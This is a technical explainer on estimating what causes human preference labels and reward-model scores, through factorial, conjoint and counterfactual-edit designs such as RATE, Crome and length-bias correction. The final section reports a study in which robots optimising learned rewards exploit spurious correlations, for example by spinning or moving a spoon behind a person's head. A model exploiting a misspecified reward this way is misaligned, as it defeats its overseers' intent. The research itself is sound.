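If the analyst can name the factors, the simplest approach is to randomise them and skip the discovery step. A factorial experiment uses every combination of the factors' values. For example, to test length and accuracy, each question needs four versions of the answer: short and correct, short with one factual error, long and correct, and long with one factual error. Each labeller sees two versions, chosen at random and shown in random order. The table gives invented results.

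| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate | Short, accurate | 50% |
| Long, inaccurate | Short, inaccurate | 60% |
| Short, accurate | Short, inaccurate | 75% |
| Long, accurate | Long, inaccurate | 67% |
| Long, accurate | Short, inaccurate | 75% |
| Short, accurate | Long, inaccurate | 67% |

The answers in the first two rows differ only in length, and the longer one wins 55% of the time on average. Length therefore affects the labels here, but it helps only when the answer contains an error. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. Perhaps a long answer looks so thorough that fewer people notice the error.

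In passive data, where better answers tend to be longer, most pairs would resemble the fifth row. The longer answer wins 75% of those comparisons, and the analyst can't tell how much of its advantage comes from length. The experiment shows that none of it does, because the short accurate answer also wins 75% of the time against the same alternative.

### How many comparisons

To tell a true win rate of 55% from 50%, the usual formula for the number of comparisons is

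n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784.

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice when the win rate is near 50%, and the 0.05 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference quadruples n, so detecting a win rate of 52.5% takes about 3,100 comparisons.

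In the example, the 784 comparisons would be split between the first two rows. This number is also just enough to detect the interaction, since the 10-point gap between 50% and 60% is twice the average effect. Detecting a five-point interaction would require four times as many comparisons.

Showing labellers the long and short versions side by side is efficient. Having them compare each version with a common reference answer instead would take four times as many comparisons in total, or about 1,570 per version, to detect a difference between win rates of 55% and 50%. But labellers who see two nearly identical answers may notice what the experimenter changed and respond to that.

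The formula assumes independent comparisons, but choices by the same person tend to be correlated. If each labeller judges 20 pairs and the correlation between choices by the same labeller is 0.05, the required number of comparisons rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,530. Choices about the same question are correlated too. If 784 people judge two answers to a single question, the result is precise for that question but is weak evidence about other questions.

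A small experiment can easily leave it unclear whether an intervention has an effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested whether explaining how language models work changes people's trust in them for health information. With roughly 380 participants, one test gave a p-value of 0.071 and another gave 0.046. The paper reports no significant effect but suggests that a larger sample might reveal a small one.

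### Many factors at once

With more factors, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of labellers. Market researchers and political scientists handle this with conjoint analysis, in which people choose between profiles whose attributes vary randomly. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013) asked 311 people to choose between imaginary candidates for US president. The candidates varied in eight attributes, including religion, income and military service, which gives 186,624 possible profiles. Each person judged six pairs, so the study covered only a small fraction of the possible profiles.

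The design still works because it estimates an average for each attribute. The average marginal component effect is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the profile's other attributes and over its opponents. In the 2 by 2 example, suppose both answers are drawn at random from the four versions, and an identical opponent counts as a coin flip. The overall win rates are then 60.5% for both accurate versions, 44% for the long inaccurate one and 35% for the short inaccurate one. The effect of length is

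((60.5 − 60.5) + (44 − 35)) / 2 = 4.5 percentage points,

and the effect of accuracy is 21 points.

These numbers depend on the mix of profiles. If 90% of the answers were accurate, the effect of length would fall to 0.8 points, even though every win rate in the table would stay the same. Hainmueller and colleagues see this dependence as both a strength and a weakness, because the analyst can choose a realistic mix but it is not always clear which mix to choose. For preference labels, the natural choice is the mix of responses that the chatbot produces.

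Testing the factors together also saves labels. Five separate experiments with 784 comparisons each would take 3,920 comparisons. In a conjoint design with two values per factor, half of the pairs differ on any given factor, so about 1,570 comparisons are enough to provide 784 for each of the five factors.

The estimate rests on three assumptions, but it doesn't require a formula such as Bradley-Terry or any theory of how people decide. The first is that a person's choice doesn't depend on the pairs they judged before, and the second is that it doesn't depend on which profile comes first. The third is that the attributes are randomised, with every combination under study having some chance of appearing. The experimenter guarantees the third and can partly test the first two by comparing results from early and later tasks, and from the left and right positions.

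### Factors that exist only in the text

An experimenter can change a candidate's age in a table without changing anything else, but can change the accuracy or completeness of a chatbot's answer only by changing its words. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call factors like accuracy and completeness latent treatments. They show that randomly assigning texts to readers is not enough to identify the effect of a latent treatment, because the texts may also differ in other ways.

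In one of the paper's invented examples, negative campaign adverts lower turnout by 5 or 11 percentage points, depending on whether the advert focuses on policy, for an average of 8. But negative adverts and other adverts differ in how often they focus on policy, and a policy focus has its own effect on turnout. Comparing people who saw a negative advert with people who saw another kind therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though each person saw a randomly chosen advert.

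The comparison would be correct if the unmeasured features either had no effect on the outcome or were unrelated to the factor of interest. Fong and Grimmer call a factor aliased when an unmeasured feature changes along with it and has an effect of its own. If a writer made every long version in the 2 by 2 experiment by adding examples, the effect attributed to length could be an effect of the examples, and recruiting more labellers would not separate the two effects.

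Fong and Grimmer judged that this was a possibility in 66% of the 29 text-based survey experiments they reviewed, and 97% used only one text per condition. They recommend writing many versions of each condition. In their own experiment, people read arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong, and the researchers tested whether mentioning an earlier American commitment helped. They wrote 100 versions of the argument about the commitment and varied the other arguments too, for a total of 555,660 possible texts. Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020.

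The variety of texts let the researchers answer an objection without collecting new data. Texts that mentioned the commitment were more likely to include a date, which might have made the commitment seem older and more important. Because some versions had no date, they could adjust for dates, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5. With one text per condition, either every treated text would have included the date or none would have.

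To test whether length affects preference labels, one can lengthen answers in several ways, such as by adding examples, caveats or repetition. If all of them raise the win rate by a similar amount, length itself is a plausible cause. If only examples raise it, the claim should be about examples rather than length.

### Letting a model supply the variation

Writing many versions by hand is slow, so some designs use the variation in language models' outputs instead. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes having two models answer a user's prompt, showing the user one answer chosen at random, and asking for a rating. The analyst records the features of both answers. Because the choice is random, users' tastes can't affect which of the two answers they see. However, the design randomises whole answers, so if one model's answers are both longer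 and more accurate, the analyst still can't separate the effect of length from that of accuracy.

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) also has a language model produce the texts, and uses the model's internal representation of each text to adjust for features other than the one of interest. The representation that generated a text should contain information about all its features, including those nobody measured. But the adjustment works only if the feature of interest can vary while the others stay fixed.

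*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) instead steers features inside a language model as the model generates text. Steering can damage the text, so the method includes a usability scale, with the lowest score for text that is repetitive, robotic or clearly off topic. Experimenters need a check like this because labellers might otherwise reject a response for its broken prose rather than for the factor under study.

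### Experiments with human judges

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary how assertive five language models were and how complex their language was. The models summarised news, described products and wrote how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the outputs, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

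Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). These results suggest that people may prefer assertive answers partly because those answers seem more accurate than they are.

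The instructions caused these differences, but it is less certain that assertiveness did. Cautious answers were also shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The main analysis leaves out refusals, and since the cautious instruction caused many of them, the remaining cautious answers may come from easier requests. Hosking and colleagues report similar conclusions with the refusals included. They also acknowledge that assertiveness could correlate with quality because good answers sound more assertive.

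Another part of the study comes closer to a clean intervention. The team showed annotators some outputs that the same model had written for a different request. This makes an output irrelevant but shouldn't make its statements less true. Annotators rightly rated these outputs as less relevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory. A bad overall impression seems to affect how annotators judge other qualities. Regressions on human ratings of each factor therefore need care, because the accuracy rating may partly measure relevance.

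*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared people's trust in plans from a language model and from a conventional planning program. The conventional planner's average trust score was 5.68 at first and 6.27 later, while the language model's was 3.97 and then 3.85. The paper attributes the gap to correctness, though the two planners may differ in other ways. Adding explanations to the language model's plans made no significant difference. This comparison is better controlled, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

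These studies collected ratings, so they don't show how often changing the features would flip a choice between two responses. They do suggest which features are worth testing in a factorial experiment with comparisons, and assertiveness is a strong candidate.

Experimenters can also randomise what labellers know. *LLM or Human?* (2026) had people evaluate three versions of a research abstract: one written by a human, one written by a language model, and one written by a human and edited by a language model. Half of the participants were told who had written each version and the rest were asked to guess, with the order of the versions rotated. The same approach could show whether a label depends on the text or on beliefs about its source.

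### What randomisation leaves open

Some combinations of factors are unnatural or impossible. A 50-word answer can't cover everything that a 500-word answer covers, and a refusal can't be complete. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out impossible or unnatural profiles, such as a doctor without a college education. Such exclusions keep the choices meaningful, but the effect of each attribute then applies only to profiles in which both of its values are possible. Similarly, an experiment on length might use only questions that have both a good short answer and a good long one. If the experimenter includes strange combinations instead, labellers may react to the strangeness.

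The results also apply only to the kinds of prompts in the experiment. An effect of length on answers to medical questions may not carry over to poems or computer code. The safest approach is to sample prompts at random from those the chatbot receives, and to use enough of them to see whether the effect varies.

An experiment gives no evidence about factors that it didn't vary. If every answer is polite, for example, the experiment can't show whether length has a different effect in rude ones. Where texts vary naturally, an analyst can look for overlooked factors afterwards. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) warns that using the same data to discover factors and estimate their effects can create identification problems and overfitting, and recommends splitting the data. Fong and Grimmer split public ratings of President Trump's tweets, using two-thirds of the data to find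 five features and the rest to estimate their effects. Tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored about 19 points lower among Republicans, on a scale from −200 to 200, and about 15 points lower after an adjustment for positive sentiment.

Finally, an experiment shows what causes new labels, which may not be what caused the labels in an existing dataset. Applying its results to that dataset requires similar labellers, instructions and prompts, and knowing how the dataset's responses differ. Suppose an experiment finds that 200 extra words raise the win rate from 50% to 55%. In an existing dataset, the longer response in each pair has about 200 extra words and wins 65% of the time. If the two settings are otherwise alike, length accounts for about a third of the longer response's advantage, and the rest must come from factors correlated with length.

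## Editing one factor at a time

An experimenter can also vary a factor by editing a finished response. A counterfactual edit is a rewrite meant to change only one factor, to show what the response would have been if that factor had been different. If only length differs between the two versions and labellers favour one of them, length caused the preference. Separately sampled long and short answers give weaker evidence because they may also differ in accuracy.

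Pairs also give more precise estimates. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across ordinary answers. Estimating the average effect of a friendlier tone with a standard error of 0.1 takes 800 friendly answers and 800 neutral ones. Only 25 pairs are enough if each answer is paired with a friendlier version of itself and the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5.

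### Recovering factors from pairs

Pairing each answer with its edited version can help identify the factors even when nobody knows what they are. Suppose accuracy a and length l are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and an editor redraws the length of every answer from the same distribution. The original and edited answers then have the same distribution, so if we compare them only as separate batches, the rotated factors u = (a + l)/√2 and v = (l − a)/√2 fit as well as a and l do. But within each pair, only l changes, while u and v both change. If we know that each edit changed a single factor, we can reject u and v.

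*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to factors that influence each other. In its setting, each pair shows a system before and after a hard intervention on one factor, which is chosen at random and not recorded. The random noise behind the other factors stays the same, but factors that depend on the changed one can change too. For example, if l = a + n, where n is noise fixed at 1, raising a from 1 to 3 also raises l from 2 to 4.

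The theorem requires continuous factors, a smooth invertible map from factors to data, and interventions on every factor. Under these conditions, the causal graph and each factor can be recovered, up to reordering the factors and applying an invertible function to each one.

1. With d factors, a pair is described by 2d numbers. After an intervention on one factor, only d + 1 of them can vary freely: the original factors and the new value. Pairs with different targets therefore lie on different thin sheets, and any rival description must match each sheet to an intervention on one of its own factors.
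2. A hard intervention sets the new value without regard to the original answer. This must also hold for the matching rival factor, so its new value can depend only on the new value of the true factor.
3. Each rival factor is therefore a true factor in different units.

In tests on simulated data and images with a few factors, the method scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on a measure of how well it separated the factors, where 1 is perfect. A similar model that assumed the factors were independent scored between 0.34 and 0.82. The method performed poorly when some factors were discrete, and its accuracy fell when there were more than about ten factors. Both limits matter for text, which has many factors, some of them discrete, such as whether an answer is a refusal.

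### Separating content from style

Often the aim is only to separate a group of factors that the edits change from a group that they leave alone. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the first group style, s, and the second content, c. Each edit may change some or all of the style factors, and content stays exactly the same:

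(c, s) becomes (c, s̃).

A network then learns to give both versions of a text the same representation, while spreading the representations of different texts as widely as possible. Without the second requirement, the network could give every text the same representation. Under the theorem's conditions, which again include continuous factors and a smooth invertible map to the data, the learned representation is an invertible function of c, a property called block identifiability. The theorem allows the factors to be correlated and content to influence style.

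Style must not influence content, however. If an editor cuts a 500-word answer to 50 words, the answer will probably become less complete, so completeness can't count as content in that pair.

"Content" here means whatever the edits never change. If the edits vary only length and formatting, flattery belongs to the content block along with accuracy. The theorem uses no preference labels, so it can't show which factors in either block affect people's choices. To find that out, an analyst still needs people to judge the edited pairs.

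### Asking a language model for the edit

Both theorems assume that each edit changes one feature of a response and nothing else. In practice, researchers usually ask a language model to make the edits, and the model often changes other features too.

Reber and colleagues publish samples of edits by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One original response asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with a description of the service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When told to make another response negative, it turned a description of what a criminal justice degree enables someone to do into a description of what it doesn't, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Because both edits changed the content as well as the tone, neither change in reward measures the effect of tone alone.

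A fixed rule can make cleaner edits when a program can check the answer. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) takes correct answers and changes one final number, one multiple-choice letter or one operator in a program. It keeps the first edit that a checker confirms is valid but wrong. The original got the highest reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the task. But even these edits can change two things at once. A wrong final number may also contradict the correct working above it, and that contradiction may have lowered the reward.

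### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), estimates the average effect of a feature on a reward model's score by having a language model rewrite each response twice. The edits don't have to be perfect.

Let y be a response that has the feature, y′ a rewrite without it, and y″ a rewrite of y′ that restores it. If R is the reward model's score, the two possible estimates for this response are

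single rewrite: R(y) − R(y′),

double rewrite: R(y″) − R(y′).

For a response that starts without the feature, y′ has it and y″ doesn't, so the subtractions are reversed. The single-rewrite estimate is R(y′) − R(y), and the double-rewrite estimate is R(y′) − R(y″). RATE averages the double-rewrite estimates over all the responses. The single-rewrite estimate compares a person's text with a language model's rewrite, while the double-rewrite estimate compares two rewrites by a language model.

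In one test, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The researchers added typos to reviews that start with a vowel and left the others clean. GPT-4o fixed the typos without being asked. The table shows two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect of a vowel, single rewrite | Effect of a vowel, double rewrite |
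|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

For the first review, the single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a penalty for vowels but is actually the penalty for typos. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so comparing them gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. Let W be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise, let z be the factors that rewriting never changes, and let e be the other factors, such as typos.

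- **Edit errors don't depend on direction.** After a rewrite, e has the same distribution whether the model added the feature or removed it.
- **Edit errors add to the reward.** The score is a sum, f(W, z) + g(e), so the value of the feature doesn't depend on e.

For a response that starts with the feature, the expected double-rewrite estimate is then

[f(1, z) + average g(e″)] − [f(0, z) + average g(e′)] = f(1, z) − f(0, z).

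The first assumption makes the two averages equal, so they cancel. Under the second, what remains is also the feature's effect in the original response, whatever typos it had. The single-rewrite estimate has an extra term, g(e) − average g(e′), which is −2.0 for the first review.

### What RATE found

As the researchers added typos to a larger share of the words in the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. The naive estimate, which compares the average scores of responses with and without the feature, also became more negative. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

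A second test used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model. Length should have little effect on how positive a review seems, so the researchers expected an effect near zero. They then selected reviews to make length and sentiment increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed much closer to zero but became steadily more negative, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

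On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also compared a reward model with a newer one designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. The RATE estimates suggested that the newer model reduced length bias less than it appeared to, and that it might penalise complexity.

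The conclusion about length depends on how the rewriting instruction makes GPT-4o lengthen answers. If GPT-4o adds useful detail, RATE estimates the combined effect of length and detail, but if it adds repetition, the estimate is closer to the effect of padding. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the instruction changes the feature under study, and they recommend reading the rewrites to check them.

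### When the errors don't cancel

Suppose a reward model scores only completeness. When GPT-4o lengthens an answer, it adds examples, and the result scores 3. When it shortens an answer, it drops some examples, and the result scores 2. For an originally long answer, RATE has GPT-4o shorten it and then lengthen it again, and compares the two rewrites, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. An originally short answer gives the same difference. RATE therefore reports that length has an effect of +1 when the true effect is zero. More rewriting doesn't help, because the error depends on the direction of the edit.

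Some evidence suggests that edits adding a feature are better than edits removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model judge rated the quality of direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. A more guided rewriting method narrowed the gap, and the first judge rated its rewrites 9.60 and 9.32. These scores don't directly test RATE's assumption, since a poor removal might leave traces of the feature without changing anything else.

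The second assumption fails if the feature's effect depends on something that rewriting changes. Suppose a list adds 1 point to a cleanly written answer and nothing to an answer with typos. If half the original answers have typos, the average effect is 0.5. GPT-4o fixes every typo in both directions, so the first assumption holds. But RATE then compares only clean answers and estimates an effect of 1, which is correct for the rewritten answers but not for the originals.

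Reber and colleagues suggest checking for errors by varying how strongly the feature is correlated with other factors in the data and seeing whether the estimate changes. This check would not detect either of these failures, because the estimate would stay the same. In the first case, RATE gives +1 regardless of how length and completeness are correlated in the original answers, and in the second it gives 1 regardless of how lists and typos are correlated. A better check is to have people or programs measure the other factors in both rewritten versions.

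### Replacing the reward model with people

RATE measures what a reward model scores highly, so its results don't directly show what caused people's labels. A version for human labels would show people y′ and y″ side by side in random order and record which one they choose. The labellers, instructions and prompts should match those of the dataset being studied. A separate group should rate the accuracy, completeness and tone of each response without knowing which feature the editor meant to change.

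If edit errors help the version with the feature in half the pairs and hurt it equally in the rest, they cancel in the average reward difference. But they still pull its win rate towards 50%, as unmeasured humour did in the earlier regression example, so real effects look smaller than they are. An experimenter who uses win rates to measure the size of an effect therefore needs edits with small errors, even if the errors cancel on average.

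Human judgments are also noisier than those of a reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time. Like the factorial experiments, the experiment would need hundreds of independent comparisons to detect a five-point change in a win rate.

### Edited pairs judged by people and models

The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes close to this design. GPT-4o exaggerated a feature in each response, then rewrote the result to remove it. People and models compared the two rewritten versions. There were 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and three of the authors judged vagueness because the questions were technical.

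Reward models disagreed with the human majority most often on vagueness and jargon. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human majority, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. Their preferences on lists were much closer to people's. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

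The reward models predicted individual choices about jargon badly, which the averages don't show. Two unrelated sets of choices with rates of 47.5% and 20.9% would differ on about 49% of pairs. The models' choices differed from people's on more than 50%, so the models did no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

The human verdicts on length are also noisy. The reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time, although these judges could also declare a tie. The overall preference for shorter versions is larger than sampling error would produce, but some of the disagreement about individual pairs probably comes from the human judges.

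The results for jargon show how much edited pairs can add to ordinary comparisons. In the reward models' training data, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. In the edited pairs, they won only 20.9% of the time. One explanation is that people dislike jargon but value the expertise that often comes with it in ordinary answers. But the prompts and labellers also differed, and the edits made jargon unusually conspicuous. In the paper's example, an edit turned an answer about healthy blood pressure and body weight into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

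Some edits also changed more than the named feature. In the example for length, the longer answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it also has more detail and more jargon. For vagueness, the instruction in one direction was to give a broad overview of many aspects, and in the other it was to cover the most relevant aspect in depth, so edit errors are probably not the same in both directions. The results are good evidence that people and reward models respond differently to these rewrites, but weaker evidence about length or vagueness alone.

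### Edits as training data

Developers also use edits to change what a reward model rewards. Srivastava and colleagues do this with a method called Crome.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with example answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. A rule labels the version that is better on that attribute as preferred.
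3. Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two answers about global warming might appear under a question about cooking pasta.
4. A filter keeps mainly the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong. The new reward model trains on these and on the original comparisons.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

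−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. The tie pairs are meant to stop the model from rewarding features such as bullet points when neither answer is relevant. They don't show that bullet points are worthless in relevant answers. A reward model could fit every tie and still favour bullet points whenever an answer addresses the question.

Crome comes with a theorem about edits that change one causal attribute at a time. It assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, and that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes and products of two of them. Editing a causal attribute must leave all the spurious ones unchanged. Spurious attributes then can't explain any difference in reward within an edited pair. For k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited pairs, the error in the recovered weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

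‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where ‖θ_rest‖₁ is the total size of all but the largest true weights. The number of spurious attributes matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm.

The theorem gives little support to Crome in practice. Its proof counts fewer than one weight among the "largest" for every 80 causal attributes, so with Crome's five, θ_rest includes every weight. The bound is then so loose that estimating every weight as zero would satisfy it. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that editing a causal attribute can change spurious ones, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. This violates the theorem's assumption, and they introduced the tie pairs partly to address the problem.

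The benchmark results are much stronger. The table compares an ordinary reward model, Crome, and RRM, an earlier method that adds responses from other questions. All use the same 9-billion-parameter language model. Except where noted, they read both answers together and predict which is better.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
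| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Difficult chat, Bradley-Terry version | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench with reworded or reformatted text | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out comparisons from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome's largest gains were on safety and reasoning, but its Bradley-Terry version did worse than RRM on difficult chat. Crome was also slightly worse than both alternatives at predicting held-out labels from its own training source. These results are consistent with Crome making reward models more robust, but they don't show that it identified what caused the original labels.

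### Length edits without the original labels

In their AAAI paper *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) focus on one unwanted factor, length. They assume that a response can be split into content and length, that an editor can change either one alone, and that a preference between equally long responses reflects the quality of their content.

The researchers sampled 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was the longer one. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce versions that changed either the length or the content while keeping the other the same. They then discarded the original labels and had a reward model score the pairs.

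Suppose the reward model gives a long answer A a score of 3 and a shorter answer B a score of 2. GPT-4o-mini cuts A to the length of B, and this version, A′, scores 1.5, so the reward model now ranks B higher. If more than half of such edits reverse the ranking, the method attributes the original choice to length and adds a training pair in which B is preferred to A′. It also adds pairs in which A is preferred to a version of the same length with worse content. The method flagged 47% of the pairs as biased by length.

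The diagnosis depends on A′ being as good as A. If shortening A removed a useful explanation, B could be better than A′ but still worse than A. A flip would then show only that the edit removed something the reward model scored highly. The team used a classifier to check that the meaning stayed the same, but small losses of detail are hard to detect.

On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer, the retrained reward model scored that answer higher 49.3% of the time, up from 24.9%. Retraining removed most of a strong bias toward long answers, but random guessing would score 50% on these comparisons, and always picking the shorter answer would score 100%. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, so neither reward model did much better than guessing on that test.

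The effect on a language model trained against the reward was larger. Its length-adjusted win rate against another model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its answers shrank by almost half. The unadjusted win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, so the length adjustment doesn't explain the whole gain.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses edits to find the training pairs on which a reward model is least reliable. It rewrites the winning answer to neutralise its format, length or tone while keeping its content, then measures how much the answer's lead over the losing one changes and whether the losing answer now scores higher. If the lead falls from 2.0 to 0.3, for example, the change is 1.7 but the preference hasn't flipped. A pair without a valid edit gets a sensitivity of zero, so a low score can mean either that the preference is stable or that it couldn't be tested.

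### Where the causal split comes from

Crome and the length method both divide factors into wanted and unwanted ones before training on the edits. In Crome, a language model chooses the causal attributes, and improving one counts, by rule, as making the answer better. In the length method, Kim and colleagues decide that length shouldn't count. People don't judge the edited pairs in either method.

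Two groups of labellers could judge the same responses, one caring only about accuracy and the other also liking length for its own sake. A pair that differs only in accuracy would be assigned the same label for both groups, as would a pair labelled a tie, so these pairs can't show that length caused the second group's choices. Training on them would reduce the reward for length in both cases, which would correct an error for the first group but override a real preference of the second.

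The division between causal and spurious attributes can also change with the question. Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as examples of spurious attributes, but for a question that asks for a table, their language model listed format and conciseness as causal. Its list is a sensible account of what makes a good answer, but it did not come from an analysis of the labels.

Srivastava and colleagues take this approach because nobody can list every unwanted feature that a reward model might exploit, while a short list of wanted ones may be enough to guide training. Editing unwanted features directly is also risky, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. They assume that the relation between the wanted attributes and the true reward would stay the same with other labellers or source models. Crome still beat the ordinary model and RRM on average when a weaker language model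 made the edits, which they take as a sign that the method does more than copy the editing model's knowledge.

This is a reasonable argument if developers want a reward model to follow endorsed reasons, but it doesn't justify calling the chosen factors the causes of people's choices.

### Checking the assigned labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on edits with assigned labels, but they compared the results with human judgements. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the original label. This assumes only that the added feature doesn't make the losing response better than the winner, which is a weaker assumption than Crome's or Kim and colleagues'.

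When the reward models were trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, their preference for longer versions fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the human figure of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by 3.6 percentage points for length and 15.1 for jargon.

That is about what we would expect if the models simply chose the edited version less often, without learning which edits people dislike. Switching a random 14.9% of the length choices from the longer version to the shorter one would reduce disagreement by 0.149 × (66.3 − 33.7) = 4.9 points. The same calculation for jargon gives about 14 points. The training therefore seems to have corrected the average preference without making the models better at judging individual answers.

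Training can also overcorrect. Reward models already favored lists about as much as people did. When the team trained them against lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though this increase is within sampling error.

Other developers could run a similar check before training by having people judge a random sample of the edited pairs. If people choose the longer version in 60% of pairs that a rule labels as ties, either the edits changed something else or people like the extra length. Separate ratings of accuracy and completeness would help show which. If the two versions are equal in quality and people still choose the longer one, the tie label overrides a real cause of their choices.

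## Testing a learned split

Suppose a method has divided what it learned about responses into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, which doesn't. These names describe what the developers wanted each part to contain. The developers need tests to find out whether accuracy ended up in the first part and length in the second.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
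|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out accuracy | The causal part predicts labels on pairs like those in training | The model hasn't learned the labels |
| 2. Weakened or reversed correlation | The reward relies little on the factor whose correlation changed | The reward relies on that factor |
| 3. Edits to a known cause | The reward responds to that cause | The reward misses something that causes the labels |
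| 4. Edits to a known non-cause | The reward ignores that factor, for edits of this size | The reward depends on it, or the edit changed something else |
| 5. Other seeds and planted factors | The split is stable, and the method can find a factor like the planted one | The split depends on chance, or the method misses known factors |
| 6. Optimisation, then human judgement | This much optimisation exposed no flaw that the judges noticed | The reward favours something that people don't |

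### Held-out accuracy

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of how little held-out accuracy can show. They simulated three robot tasks, which were reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. A program generated the preference labels from a known reward, so the team knew what caused them. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. The table compares this robot with one trained on the true reward.

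| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the unsuccessful robots above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not the robots' training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes it.

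Tien and colleagues then removed distractor features, such as joint speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. This greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot, because distance to the mouth was a real cause that the model used wrongly. Even a perfect separation of causes from non-causes would not have fixed that error.

Noise in the labels made the robots much worse, but for two of the four kinds of noise, held-out accuracy was at least as high as without noise. Hiding a cause also hurt performance. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it couldn't. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

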